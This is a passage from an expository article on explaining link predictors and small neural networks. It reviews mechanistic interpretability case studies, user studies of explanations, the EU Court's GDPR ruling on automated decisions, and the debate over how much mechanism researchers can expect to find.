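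These accounts are short because the relations themselves can be described briefly. If the 900 answers followed no pattern, recording them would take 900 bits. Assigning each of 30 items to one of three classes takes only about 48 bits, and ordering the items takes about 108.

Training doesn't always produce the short account. Baek and colleagues varied the depth of the decoder and found that the models predicted unseen pairs well only at intermediate depths. A decoder that is too simple can't fit even the training pairs, while one that is too powerful can fit them with almost any embeddings, so training doesn't push the items into clusters and the model memorises the pairs. An analyst who examined such a model would find 30 arbitrary vectors and a decoder adapted to them.

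The paper also has a theory of why clusters form. Take two items that belong together, at a distance of 2r, and let a measure how strongly the decoder responds to the difference between them. Training can remove the unwanted difference in output by shrinking either r or a:

rate of change of r = −η_enc · a² · r

rate of change of a = −2 · η_dec · r² · a,

where η_enc and η_dec are the learning rates of the encoder and decoder. If r reaches zero first, the items merge and the model generalises. If a reaches zero first, they stay apart. When both start at 1, the items merge if the encoder's learning rate is more than twice the decoder's. In experiments with three relations, the border between generalising and memorising followed the predicted relationship between the two rates.

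In these experiments, as with the family-tree network, the researchers knew from the start which properties to look for. Real networks come with no such list. The edges of the drug graph ogbl-ddi would take about 5.5 million bits to write down if they were placed at random, with only their total number fixed. They surely follow some pattern, but nobody can say how short their shortest description is, or whether a person could read it.

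### Labelling pairs of numbers

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stephen Casper describes a test in which the analysts didn't have this advantage. In 2023 he made up a rule for labelling pairs of numbers, trained a one-layer transformer on it, and challenged others to recover the rule from the network. The numbers x and y run from 0 to 112, so there are 12,769 pairs, and the network saw half of the labels in training. The rule, which he revealed afterwards, computes a score:

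1. Start at 0 and add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder on division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. If x + y is less than 133 and the score is below −3, add 5.5.
5. The label is 1 if the score is at least 0.

The network labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, worked out most of its mechanism without finding the rule. They first froze its attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much to take from each position in the input, at its average values. The frozen network gave the same label as the original for 92.9% of pairs. It simply adds a vector for x to a vector for y, and two directions of the sum settle nearly every label:

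label 1 if f₁(x) + g₁(y) > t₁ and f₂(x) + g₂(y) > t₂.

This formula agreed with the frozen network on 97.9% of pairs and with the full network on 91.5%. A further test replaced the internal values that the formula treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs, and about 94% of the full network's labels stayed the same.

Each of f₁, g₁, f₂ and g₂ is a list of 113 numbers, so 452 numbers and two thresholds replace 12,769 labels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no equation for the lists. They concluded that the network had mostly memorised the training labels in compressed form and interpolated the rest, and that it did not contain the original rule.

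Another researcher later gave a different account of the same network. For a fixed x, the correct labels form a row as y runs from 0 to 112, and each row follows one of six patterns: all 1, all 0, one switch in either direction, or two switches in either order. On this account, the network learns which pattern each row has and roughly where the labels switch. For example, some neurons push the right-hand part of certain rows towards 0, while others push whole rows towards 1. Four neurons chosen from 1,024 reproduced 98.7% of the network's labels. Attention also seemed to matter more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had thought, since restoring it in two of the eight heads raised agreement with the full network from 92.9% to 98.9%.

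The two accounts overlap. If g₁ and g₂ rose or fell steadily with y, each condition in the formula would hold only on one side of some value of y, and together the two conditions could produce five of the six row patterns, all except the one that goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The actual values of g₁ and g₂ rise and fall irregularly, so the formula isn't limited to those five, but the row patterns are much harder to see in it. The later researcher wasn't certain of the new account, and pointed out that if it is right and the earlier one wrong, the replacement test failed to expose the error.

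### Is "it interpolates" an explanation?

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn wanted to know what the model does, and they didn't expect the original rule to improve predictions of its behaviour, so they didn't see the missing rule as a failure. Casper agreed that this was no loss for mechanistic interpretability in general, but he accepted the solution only with a qualification. He took it as evidence that networks often don't contain a neat program, and that even an excellent mechanistic understanding of a model may teach us little about its subject. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's standard is the right one for explaining the model's answers, because such an explanation shouldn't include a rule that the network never learned.

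Saying that the network interpolates is only informative if we know which points it interpolates between. In step 3 of the rule, the amount added jumps from −5 in row 100 to +2 in row 101, so the network can't fill in a row by copying the neighbouring one. It still learned these jumps well, perhaps because it saw about half of the labels in every row. Its mistakes lie near the curved boundaries, and Casper notes that nobody has explained this contrast. Interpolating within rows could explain part of it, since the network would have to estimate each switching point from the gaps in its training labels. The later researcher similarly suggested that a network could follow a coherent procedure for rows and interpolate only the switching points.

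So "it interpolates" is best read as a claim about where the four lists came from. An analyst could test this claim by retraining the model without some of the labels near a boundary and checking whether the switching point moves. Predicting the label of a particular pair still requires the lists, whose 452 numbers don't correspond to any known property of x or y.

The same two researchers had more success with Casper's other challenge, which involved a small image classifier. They recovered the classifier's rule, which depended on an image's distance from one reference image. But even small networks can be hard to interpret. In a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on reverse engineering, a team reports that networks for recognising handwritten digits were easy to analyse without a hidden layer, but that adding one produced neurons the team couldn't make sense of.

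### Completing the table of a group

Mathematicians have fully described some relations, which makes it easier to check an account of a network that learned them. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two of these, a and b, gives a third, a∘b, which here means "do b, then a". The table of all such combinations has 14,400 cells. We can read each cell as a fact in a knowledge graph, with a as the subject, b as the relation and a∘b as the object, so a network that learns part of the table and fills in the rest is completing a graph.

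The hours on a clock give a simpler group. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. If each hour is a rotation by 30 degrees, the network can score every candidate c with

2 cos(30° · (a + b − c)).

For a = 9 and b = 5, this is 2 when c is 2, and 1.73 when c is 1 or 3. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalise the idea to any finite group. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. In their account, the network

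1. looks up the matrices of a and b,
2. multiplies them to get the matrix of a∘b, and
3. scores each candidate c by multiplying the result by the matrix of c's inverse and adding up the diagonal, which gives the highest total when c = a∘b.

They supported this with a network trained on the rearrangements of five objects. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in its scores. Keeping only that part lowered the test loss by 70%, and removing the rest made no difference. The embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, exactly as many as the two representations need.

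Different training runs produced different representations, so the account describes a family of mechanisms, and an analyst has to inspect each network to see which ones it uses. Why training produces one representation rather than another is still an open question.

Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), studied the same task and the same kind of network but explained it differently. They argue that the network uses cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a smaller group inside the full one divides the elements into. For example, the rearrangements that move the second object to the fourth place form a coset of 24. Cosets narrow down the answer because if b moves the second object to the fourth place, and a moves whatever is in the fourth place to the first, then a∘b moves the second object to the first place.

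Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The representation's matrices shuffle a small set of vectors stored in the weights. For five objects there are five of these vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. If we write out their formula for this case, it simplifies to

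score(c) = K − Σ ReLU[ v(a⁻¹(c(j))) − v(b(j)) ], summed over the five objects j.

K is a constant, v assigns a number to each of the five places, and c(j) is the place where c moves object j. The term a⁻¹(c(j)) is the place from which a moves an object to c(j).

If c is the right answer, that place is b(j) for every object, so every term is zero and the score is K. For any other candidate, some places differ. The differences in brackets always add up to zero, so if the five numbers are all different, at least one difference is positive and the candidate scores below K. For example, with three objects and the numbers 0, 1 and 3, if b swaps the first two places and a swaps the last two, the candidate that leaves everything in place scores K − 3.

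This formula shows why there was evidence for both earlier accounts. The vectors belong to a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues said. Each hidden neuron compares a number that depends only on a's coset with one that depends only on b's, which fits the account of Stander and colleagues. The ReLU comparison has the effect of a matrix multiplication, although it is a different operation.

### Proofs as a test of an explanation

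Wu and colleagues also wanted a stricter test than correlations and ablations, since those had supported two different accounts. They turn an explanation into a proof that the network is accurate:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each pair of inputs, work out by how much the right answer leads in the idealised version.
3. Put an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
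4. Count the pairs for which the lead is too large for that difference to overturn.

The count gives a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy. A false explanation can't inflate this minimum, because a poor idealised version makes the limit in step 3 large. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy, so the proof is useful only if it takes less work. An explanation helps because it removes the need to check each case from scratch.

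For rearrangements of five objects, the proof ran three times as fast as checking every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues could get no useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone, so their account captures more than those did. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55% of networks, which may contain something the account leaves out, or the proof's bounds may be too loose. A threefold speedup is also modest for a task whose mathematics was known in advance.

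### Storing edges as a lookup table or a geometry

A transformer can memorise a graph if developers train it to name a neighbour of any node it receives. It is then a link predictor that no longer needs the graph. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, compare two ways in which it could store the edges:

lookup: score(u, v) = φ(u)ᵀ W φ(v)

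geometric: score(u, v) = z(u) · z(v).

In the lookup, the vectors φ are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular, and the matrix W stores which pairs have an edge. In the geometric version, the arrangement of the embeddings stores the edges, as in the dot-product decoder.

Suppose a graph consists of two separate paths, p–q–r and s–t–w, with each node also linked to itself. We can represent each node with two numbers, one for each path, by keeping the two eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix with the largest eigenvalues. Nodes p and r then have the embedding (0.78, 0), and q has (1.10, 0).

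| Pair | Lookup score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| p and q, joined by an edge | 1 | 0.85 |
| p and r, two steps apart | 0 | 0.60 |
| p and s, on different paths | 0 | 0 |

The lookup contains the exact edges and nothing else. The geometry is less exact, but it shows that p and r belong together even though no training example contains both.

To find out which kind of storage transformers use, Noroozizadeh and colleagues built graphs with many separate paths of equal length from one root. They trained the network on all the edges and, for some paths, also trained it to name the first node after the root given the last node. They then tested it on the other paths. With a lookup, the network would have to step back along the path one edge at a time within a single prediction, which is very hard to learn. Yet accuracy reached as high as 100% on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The embeddings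 of the first and last nodes on a path were more alike than those of nodes on different paths, so the network could find the answer by similarity.

It's less clear why training produces the geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four plausible causes and found evidence against each.

| Suggested cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training on whole paths rewards it | It also appears after training on single edges |
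| The network has no room for a lookup | Small networks of the same design fit the edges as a lookup when their embeddings are frozen, and the geometry appears even without dropout or a penalty on large weights |
| A lookup takes longer to find | On a tiny graph, the lookup formed in two training steps and the geometry in about 100 |
| A lookup is a longer description | On sparse graphs, the lookup is at most twice as complex as the geometry |

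Crowding may cause the overlaps in the tiny predictor, but it can't explain these results, because related nodes overlap here even when there are enough directions for every node to have its own. The paper describes its arguments as informal and notes that a subtler pressure of the same kinds could still be responsible.

A simpler model in the style of Node2Vec, the random-walk embedding method, has been easier to analyse. It has one embedding per node, scores pairs by dot product, and trains on single edges, so it can't use a lookup in the ordinary sense. The embeddings had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes in the small test graphs, but after training they used only a few. For a ring or a grid, they used two. These were the strongest smooth patterns on the graph, in which neighbouring nodes have similar values, so they reflect its overall shape.

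Training changes the embeddings by multiplying them by a matrix that itself depends on them. In the experiments, the weaker patterns faded from the embeddings, while the matrix came to have no effect on the strong ones. These changes stop the updates. This describes how the geometry can arise without a shortage of space, but the proof is partial because it doesn't establish exactly which solution training reaches, or how fast.

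The two-layer analysis also can't explain why a deeper network learns the geometry rather than the lookup, because the lookup isn't available in the two-layer model. The geometry was less tidy in transformers than in the simple model, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that some lookup remains mixed in. All the evidence comes from artificial graphs of a few shapes, so the results might differ on a social network.

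An analyst can misread a geometric store by assuming that similar embeddings mean an edge. In some of the deeper networks, and in those with separate embedding tables for input and output nodes, neighbours had embeddings far apart and nodes two steps away had similar ones, so the analyst would miss real edges and infer false ones.

### Graph networks trained on known algorithms

The most complete account so far concerns a graph neural network that computes shortest paths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the distance from a source node to every other node by repeating one step:

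new distance of v = smallest value of (distance of u + length of edge u–v), over all neighbours u of v.

A network that takes the minimum over each node's neighbours can copy this step directly. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) searched such a network for a circuit, a small set of connections that carries out the computation. They fed it a normal graph and a corrupted one, with all edge lengths set to zero and the source's starting value swapped with that of the other nodes. They then used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed to the difference in output, and assembled the top-scoring connections into complete paths from input to output. One of their scoring methods adapts integrated gradients, which normally scores inputs, to score connections.

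The search returned ten of the network's 18,240 connections. Run alone, these gave an error of 0.0545 on the test graphs, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Without them, the error rose to about 21,871. The ten connections also matched the smallest circuit that is theoretically possible. He and colleagues had trained the network with an existing method that penalizes the total size of the weights. Earlier work had proved that a network trained this way must learn Bellman–Ford. We therefore know what this network computes, how it does so, and largely why training produced that computation.

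The network predicted distances well after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the ten-connection circuit couldn't do so on its own until about 3,000. In between, the network relied on a larger circuit, which the penalty gradually trimmed. An analyst who stopped training as soon as the test results looked good would have had to explain this larger, messier circuit.

He and colleagues then trained a network on a second task as well, which was to say whether a node can be reached from the source at all. It got every test case right. The circuit showed that it didn't trace connections for this task. It took its internal value for the distance, d, and computed

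2.65 − 0.293 · d.

A node counts as reachable if this is positive, that is, if d is below about 9. Nodes with no path to the source keep a very large starting value, so they fail the test. But a reachable node should also fail if its path from the source is long enough. Testing on graphs much larger than the training graphs didn't reveal this shortcut. Knowing the mechanism lets us identify a kind of input on which to expect mistakes, which the accuracy figures didn't.

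The method has worked less well on less tidy networks. He and colleagues trained one network on seven graph algorithms, and it learned some of them poorly, with a test accuracy of 36% on depth-first search. They still found circuits, each with under 1% of the network's 99,712 connections, that influenced particular tasks. The circuits for related algorithms, such as the three that use edge lengths, shared many connections. These circuits show where the computation happens, but nobody has yet turned them into readable steps the way researchers did with the ten connections. For an ordinary link predictor, there is also no known algorithm to compare a circuit with.

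### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even a mechanism that reproduces every answer may not be the only candidate. One of the relations in the experiments of Baek and colleagues links two items if exactly one of them belongs to a chosen set. Let x and y be 1 for members of the set and 0 for the rest. Both of these formulas are then correct for every pair:

A = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

B = ReLU(x + y) − 2 · ReLU(x + y − 1).

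Formula A checks for a member followed by a non-member, or the reverse. Formula B counts the members and cancels the count if there are two. From the answers alone, we can't tell which one a network uses. (The networks of Wu and colleagues used a version of A to work out whether a combined rearrangement is odd or even.)

Inspecting a network's neurons doesn't always identify a single mechanism. Suppose a network has all four neurons, outputs the average of A and B, and predicts a link if the result exceeds 0.25. If we keep only the two neurons of A, the output is 0.5 for linked pairs and 0 for the others, so every prediction stays correct. The same happens if we keep only B. Two circuits that share no neurons therefore both pass a sufficiency test, and an analyst would take whichever one they found first to be the mechanism.

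Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied trained networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

One reply is to require that a circuit also be necessary. In the four-neuron network, removing either A or B alone leaves the predictions unchanged, so each fails the necessity test, which gives the analyst a reason to look for a backup. The ten connections in the shortest-path network passed both tests. However, a necessity test can't distinguish between two interpretations of the same neurons. Neither can a proof of accuracy, since two different explanations could both lead to a good guarantee.

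Méloux and colleagues also discuss a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Casper similarly judges interpretability work by whether it yields new predictions about interesting inputs, lets people change the model's behaviour, or lets them replace the model with something simpler. By these criteria, the choice between A and B may not matter as long as every item is clearly in the set or outside it. But a trained embedding could give an item a membership of 0.5. For two such items, A gives 0 and B gives 1, so an analyst who chose the wrong formula would predict the wrong answer.

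## What explanation can an analyst reasonably ask for?

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what the analyst wants to do with it, as the choice between formulas A and B shows.

A user may want to check a single friend suggestion. A developer may want to forecast how the model will score people who join next month, or to find a shortcut, which is a pattern that gives right answers on the test data for the wrong reason. Someone who didn't get a loan may want to contest the decision. A biologist may care about drugs and not about the model.

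| Purpose | Explanation that serves it | Test it should pass | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one prediction | The edges, features or training facts that the score depends on | Remove them and run the model again, or retrain it if it looks up stored embeddings | Whether the model treats similar pairs the same way |
| Finding a shortcut | A hypothesis about a measure or circuit, such as "the score follows degree" | Build inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers | Whether there are other shortcuts |
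| Forecasting behaviour on new nodes | A rule or short formula, with a statement of where it applies | Use it to predict the model's scores for pairs that played no part in finding it | What the model does outside that range |
| Contesting a decision | The personal data that the model used, and a change that would have reversed the result | Make the change and run the model again | Whether the decision was fair |
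| Learning about the domain | A pattern that recurs in separately trained models | New observations or experiments | Whether a particular model relies on the pattern |

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Kelpie's three facts about Penarth pass the first, because retraining without them changed the answer, but this doesn't guarantee that the same kinds of facts would matter for another Welsh town. An analyst who wants to learn about the domain has to check the explanation against evidence from outside the model, because if the model has learned something false, a faithful explanation will repeat it.

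### Standards for an explanation

Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates three properties that people often group together as transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if a person can explain in words what every input, parameter and step means. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove something about its result, for example that it always reaches the same solution.

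A dot product of two stored embeddings is simulatable, since a person can do the sixteen multiplications on paper in a few minutes. It isn't decomposable, because the individual entries have no fixed meaning. Decomposability also requires meaningful inputs, so even a short weighted sum of the node2vec numbers that Borile and colleagues used as drug features would not be decomposable. The dot product's algorithmic transparency depends on how the developer fits the embeddings. Singular value decomposition gives the best possible fit in squared error, and (barring ties) everyone who runs it on the same table gets the same scores. Gradient descent from random starting vectors guarantees neither.

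A description of a model's general behaviour has to trade accuracy against brevity. Its accuracy is how often it agrees with the model, which depends heavily on which pairs the analyst tests. The large citation benchmark has about 31 million edges among more than four trillion pairs. If a predictor accepts about as many pairs as there are edges, the useless description "it never predicts a link" agrees with it on more than 99.999% of pairs. An analyst learns more by measuring agreement on pairs where simple descriptions differ, such as those that share neighbours but that the model rejects.

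Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation or how well it fits what they already believe. *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, a study on finding new uses for existing drugs, describes a test closer to plausibility. It compares the study's explanations with 464 entries from DrugMechDB, a hand-curated collection of explanations of why particular drugs work for particular diseases.

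A match with the database shows that an explanation agrees with known biology, but not that the model used that biology. Suppose a model ranks drugs only by how many neighbours they have. An explainer that searches the graph for sensible paths could still return the textbook mechanism. The faithful explanation, "this drug has many recorded links", would match the database poorly, although it is the one a developer most needs to see.

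### What people do with explanations

The best evidence on whether visible, simple models help people comes from research that doesn't involve graphs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people from an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that adds up weighted features. The model had either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either the prediction and the weights or the prediction alone. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models almost always gave the same rounded prediction, so that differences in behaviour would come from the presentation.

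The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without any model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow the model any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

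The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models add $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

Visible weights did no such harm in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, the harm came back, but it essentially disappeared when a message warned participants about the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people too much information, so they overlooked the odd apartment.

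The researchers had designed that apartment by reading the weights and noticing that the model overvalued bathrooms. Seeing the model's internals therefore helped people looking for failures but hindered people using the predictions. A developer checking whether a link predictor relies on a shortcut may benefit from its full formula. A warning that the candidate has far more neighbours than usual could help a user checking one friend suggestion more than a list of 600 pair terms would. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used laypeople, one kind of model and one task.

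Showing fewer features isn't a reliable remedy either. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) describes a user study that found no evidence that the number of features affects how well people identify the more accurate model.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PaGE-Link*, asked people about explanations of links. Their method explains a prediction by paths between the two nodes. Like GNNExplainer, it learns a mask over the edges, but it also raises the weights of edges on promising paths. It scores a path by

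score(path) = Σ [ log(mask of the edge) − log(degree of the node it leads to) ], summed over the path's edges.

Short paths that avoid well-connected nodes rank highest. In one of the paper's examples, a shop recommends vanilla ice cream to someone who bought vanilla cookies. A path through "vanilla" is more informative than one through "grocery", which connects many items. If "vanilla" has 10 neighbours and "grocery" has 1,000, the path through "grocery" ranks higher only when the product of its masks is more than 100 times larger. Favouring paths like the one through "vanilla" makes the explanations easier to read, but the customer could still see the explanation about vanilla even if the model relied on "grocery".

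For the survey, Zhang and colleagues took 100 predictions that an author would like a certain paper. They showed each with three unlabelled explanations, one from PaGE-Link and the other two from adapted versions of GNNExplainer and a related method. The respondents ranged from graduate students to professors, and some knew nothing about graph neural networks. They picked PaGE-Link's as the best explanation of why the model made the prediction in 78.79% of 340 answers, compared with the third expected from random choices. A typical PaGE-Link explanation was that the author's co-author had written the paper, while the other methods often returned edges that didn't connect the author to the paper.

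The respondents had no way to check the explanations against the model, so the survey measured plausibility. The study's numerical test has a related weakness. The researchers created the links to be predicted by joining authors to papers wherever a short path without well-connected nodes existed, and counted those paths as the correct explanations. On this test, where 1 is perfect, PaGE-Link's mask scored 0.928 and GNNExplainer's scored 0.829. But PaGE-Link favours this kind of path, and the model may not have learned the rule that created the links.

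Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) tested faithfulness and usefulness separately in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*. Their system, TxGNN, ranks existing drugs for 17,080 diseases using a graph neural network with a DistMult decoder and a medical knowledge graph of about 8 million edges. The explainer gives each edge an importance between 0 and 1 and shows users paths that connect the drug to the disease.

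To test faithfulness, they kept only the edges with an importance above 0.5, which were 14.9% of the total on average. The system's accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.886. When they removed those edges and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 0.628. Together, the important edges therefore carry nearly all the information the model needs. However, 14.9% of the whole graph would be about 1.2 million edges, and a doctor sees only a few paths, so the test provides little evidence about any one of them.

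In a pilot study, five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct. Huang and colleagues report that explanations raised the experts' accuracy by 46% and their confidence by 49%, and that the experts spent more time thinking. Eleven of the 12 experts agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable.

The gain in accuracy could come from better judgement or simply from accepting more predictions. Accepting all 16 predictions instead of a random half would raise accuracy from an average of 50% to 75%, a relative gain of 50%, without any ability to tell good predictions from bad ones. The extra thinking time suggests that the experts did more than accept the predictions without considering them. A larger study could use equal numbers of right and wrong predictions and report how often an explanation persuades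 experts to accept a wrong one.

### A legal standard

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people who contest an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

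According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, a Vienna court had held that the customer should receive, among other things, the data behind the assessment and the mathematical formula behind the score. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice instead required the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Providing just an algorithm is not enough, because it isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that a detailed description of every step isn't either.

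The Court adds that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the inputs would have changed the prediction. For link predictors, this means the Court asks for an input-level account and treats a mechanistic account alone as insufficient. For example, if a service accepted pairs with a score of at least 1, it could tell u that losing the edge to q would have reversed the decision about v, which the two products used to compute the score of 2.4 would not show.

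Edges complicate this, because each one is data about two people. "We would have accepted you without your link to q" reveals something about q. When a company believes an explanation contains other people's protected data or trade secrets, the Court requires the company to give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests. A national law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

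"Different data" is also ambiguous if the model looks up stored embeddings, because the company would have to retrain it, perhaps several times, to see how often the changed record reverses the decision. The case concerned a credit score, and it is unclear how courts would apply the judgment to this kind of model.

### How much mechanism to expect

Researchers also disagree, mostly about large language models, over whether a short mechanistic account is a realistic goal. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. A month later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more of this work in an essay and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) discuss both in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* and argue that researchers should assume mechanistic interpretability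 won't succeed.

Part of their argument is that the weights of a leading AI model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model might have been enough. They add that compression loses the rare cases in which no simple rule works, and that the risks often lie in these cases. They also list methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed. In one example, analysing a 70-billion-parameter model took months and explained only part of one task.

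The size argument is much weaker for a small link predictor. With the 1,433 word features of Cora as input, Kipf and Welling's auto-encoder has 46,368 weights, or about 185 kilobytes at four bytes each. A one-kilobyte explanation would be 185 times smaller than the model, rather than a billion times smaller. Sometimes a far smaller model is enough, such as the ten-connection circuit for shortest paths that He and colleagues found in 2026.

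The argument about rare cases still applies to small models. When Turner, Wu and Batson expanded a one-layer language model in 2026, they estimated that keeping 90% of the benefit would take more weights than the original model had parameters. A predictor that has memorised thousands of drug interactions may also have no short description that includes the exceptions.

Researchers who look for complete accounts of small models can answer that such accounts can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss, as that circuit did, or support a guarantee of accuracy, as Wu and colleagues' explanation did. But these successes came from tasks whose mathematics people already knew, so they are weak evidence that the approach would work on a social network.

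Hendrycks and Hiscott support some study of a model's internals, but they recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists start with weather systems rather than molecules. For a link predictor, this could mean studying groups of nodes and directions in the embedding space before individual weights.

Others judge an explanation by what people can do with it. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue from 2023, one participant wanted researchers to use their explanations for a practical task and compare the results with those of other methods. Another thought an explanation could be useful even if it covered only an important part of a model.

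They also disagreed about how much of a model's performance an explanation has to cover. Researchers commonly measure this by replacing a component with its explanation and checking how much better the model does than when the component outputs only its average. One participant objected that, on such a scale, the small early model GPT-2 is already most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation that covers 90% of GPT-4's performance could therefore omit everything that makes it more capable than GPT-2. The proposed standard was about 99%, which the other side considered unrealistic for models made of many interacting rules of thumb. One of the best examples they had, an explanation of a single component in GPT-2, covered 77%, or 30% to 40% in a more specific version.

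Comparing explanations with other methods has since influenced research decisions. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that DeepMind lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal values as combinations of a few active features, after disappointing results. The method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The obvious baseline for explaining a link predictor that takes the graph as input is to edit an edge and run the model again. An analyst can often answer a question about one prediction this way with very little computation, so a mechanistic account has to offer something more, such as a forecast for pairs that nobody has tested. Judging explanations by their usefulness also has a weakness, because an explanation that works for today's users may fail on inputs they haven't met.

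### An explanation of the tiny predictor

An analyst can make any explanation safer to use by adding its scope, its error and what it leaves out. For the tiny predictor with its original vectors, the result could read as follows:

> The model compares every neighbour of one node with every neighbour of the other and adds up the similarities of their stored vectors. A node's similarity with itself is 1, and the other similarities are 0.6 for p and q, 0.8 for q and r, and 0 for p and r. Nodes u and v score 2.4, of which 1.0 comes from their shared neighbour q and 1.4 from pairs of different neighbours. Without the edge between u and q, they would score 0.6. This description gives the model's exact raw score for any two nodes whose neighbours are all among p, q and r. The shorter description "it counts shared neighbours" would give u and v a score of 1, which is 1.4 too low. Neither description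 covers why p and q have similar vectors, how a retrained model would score the pair, or whether u and v are really linked.
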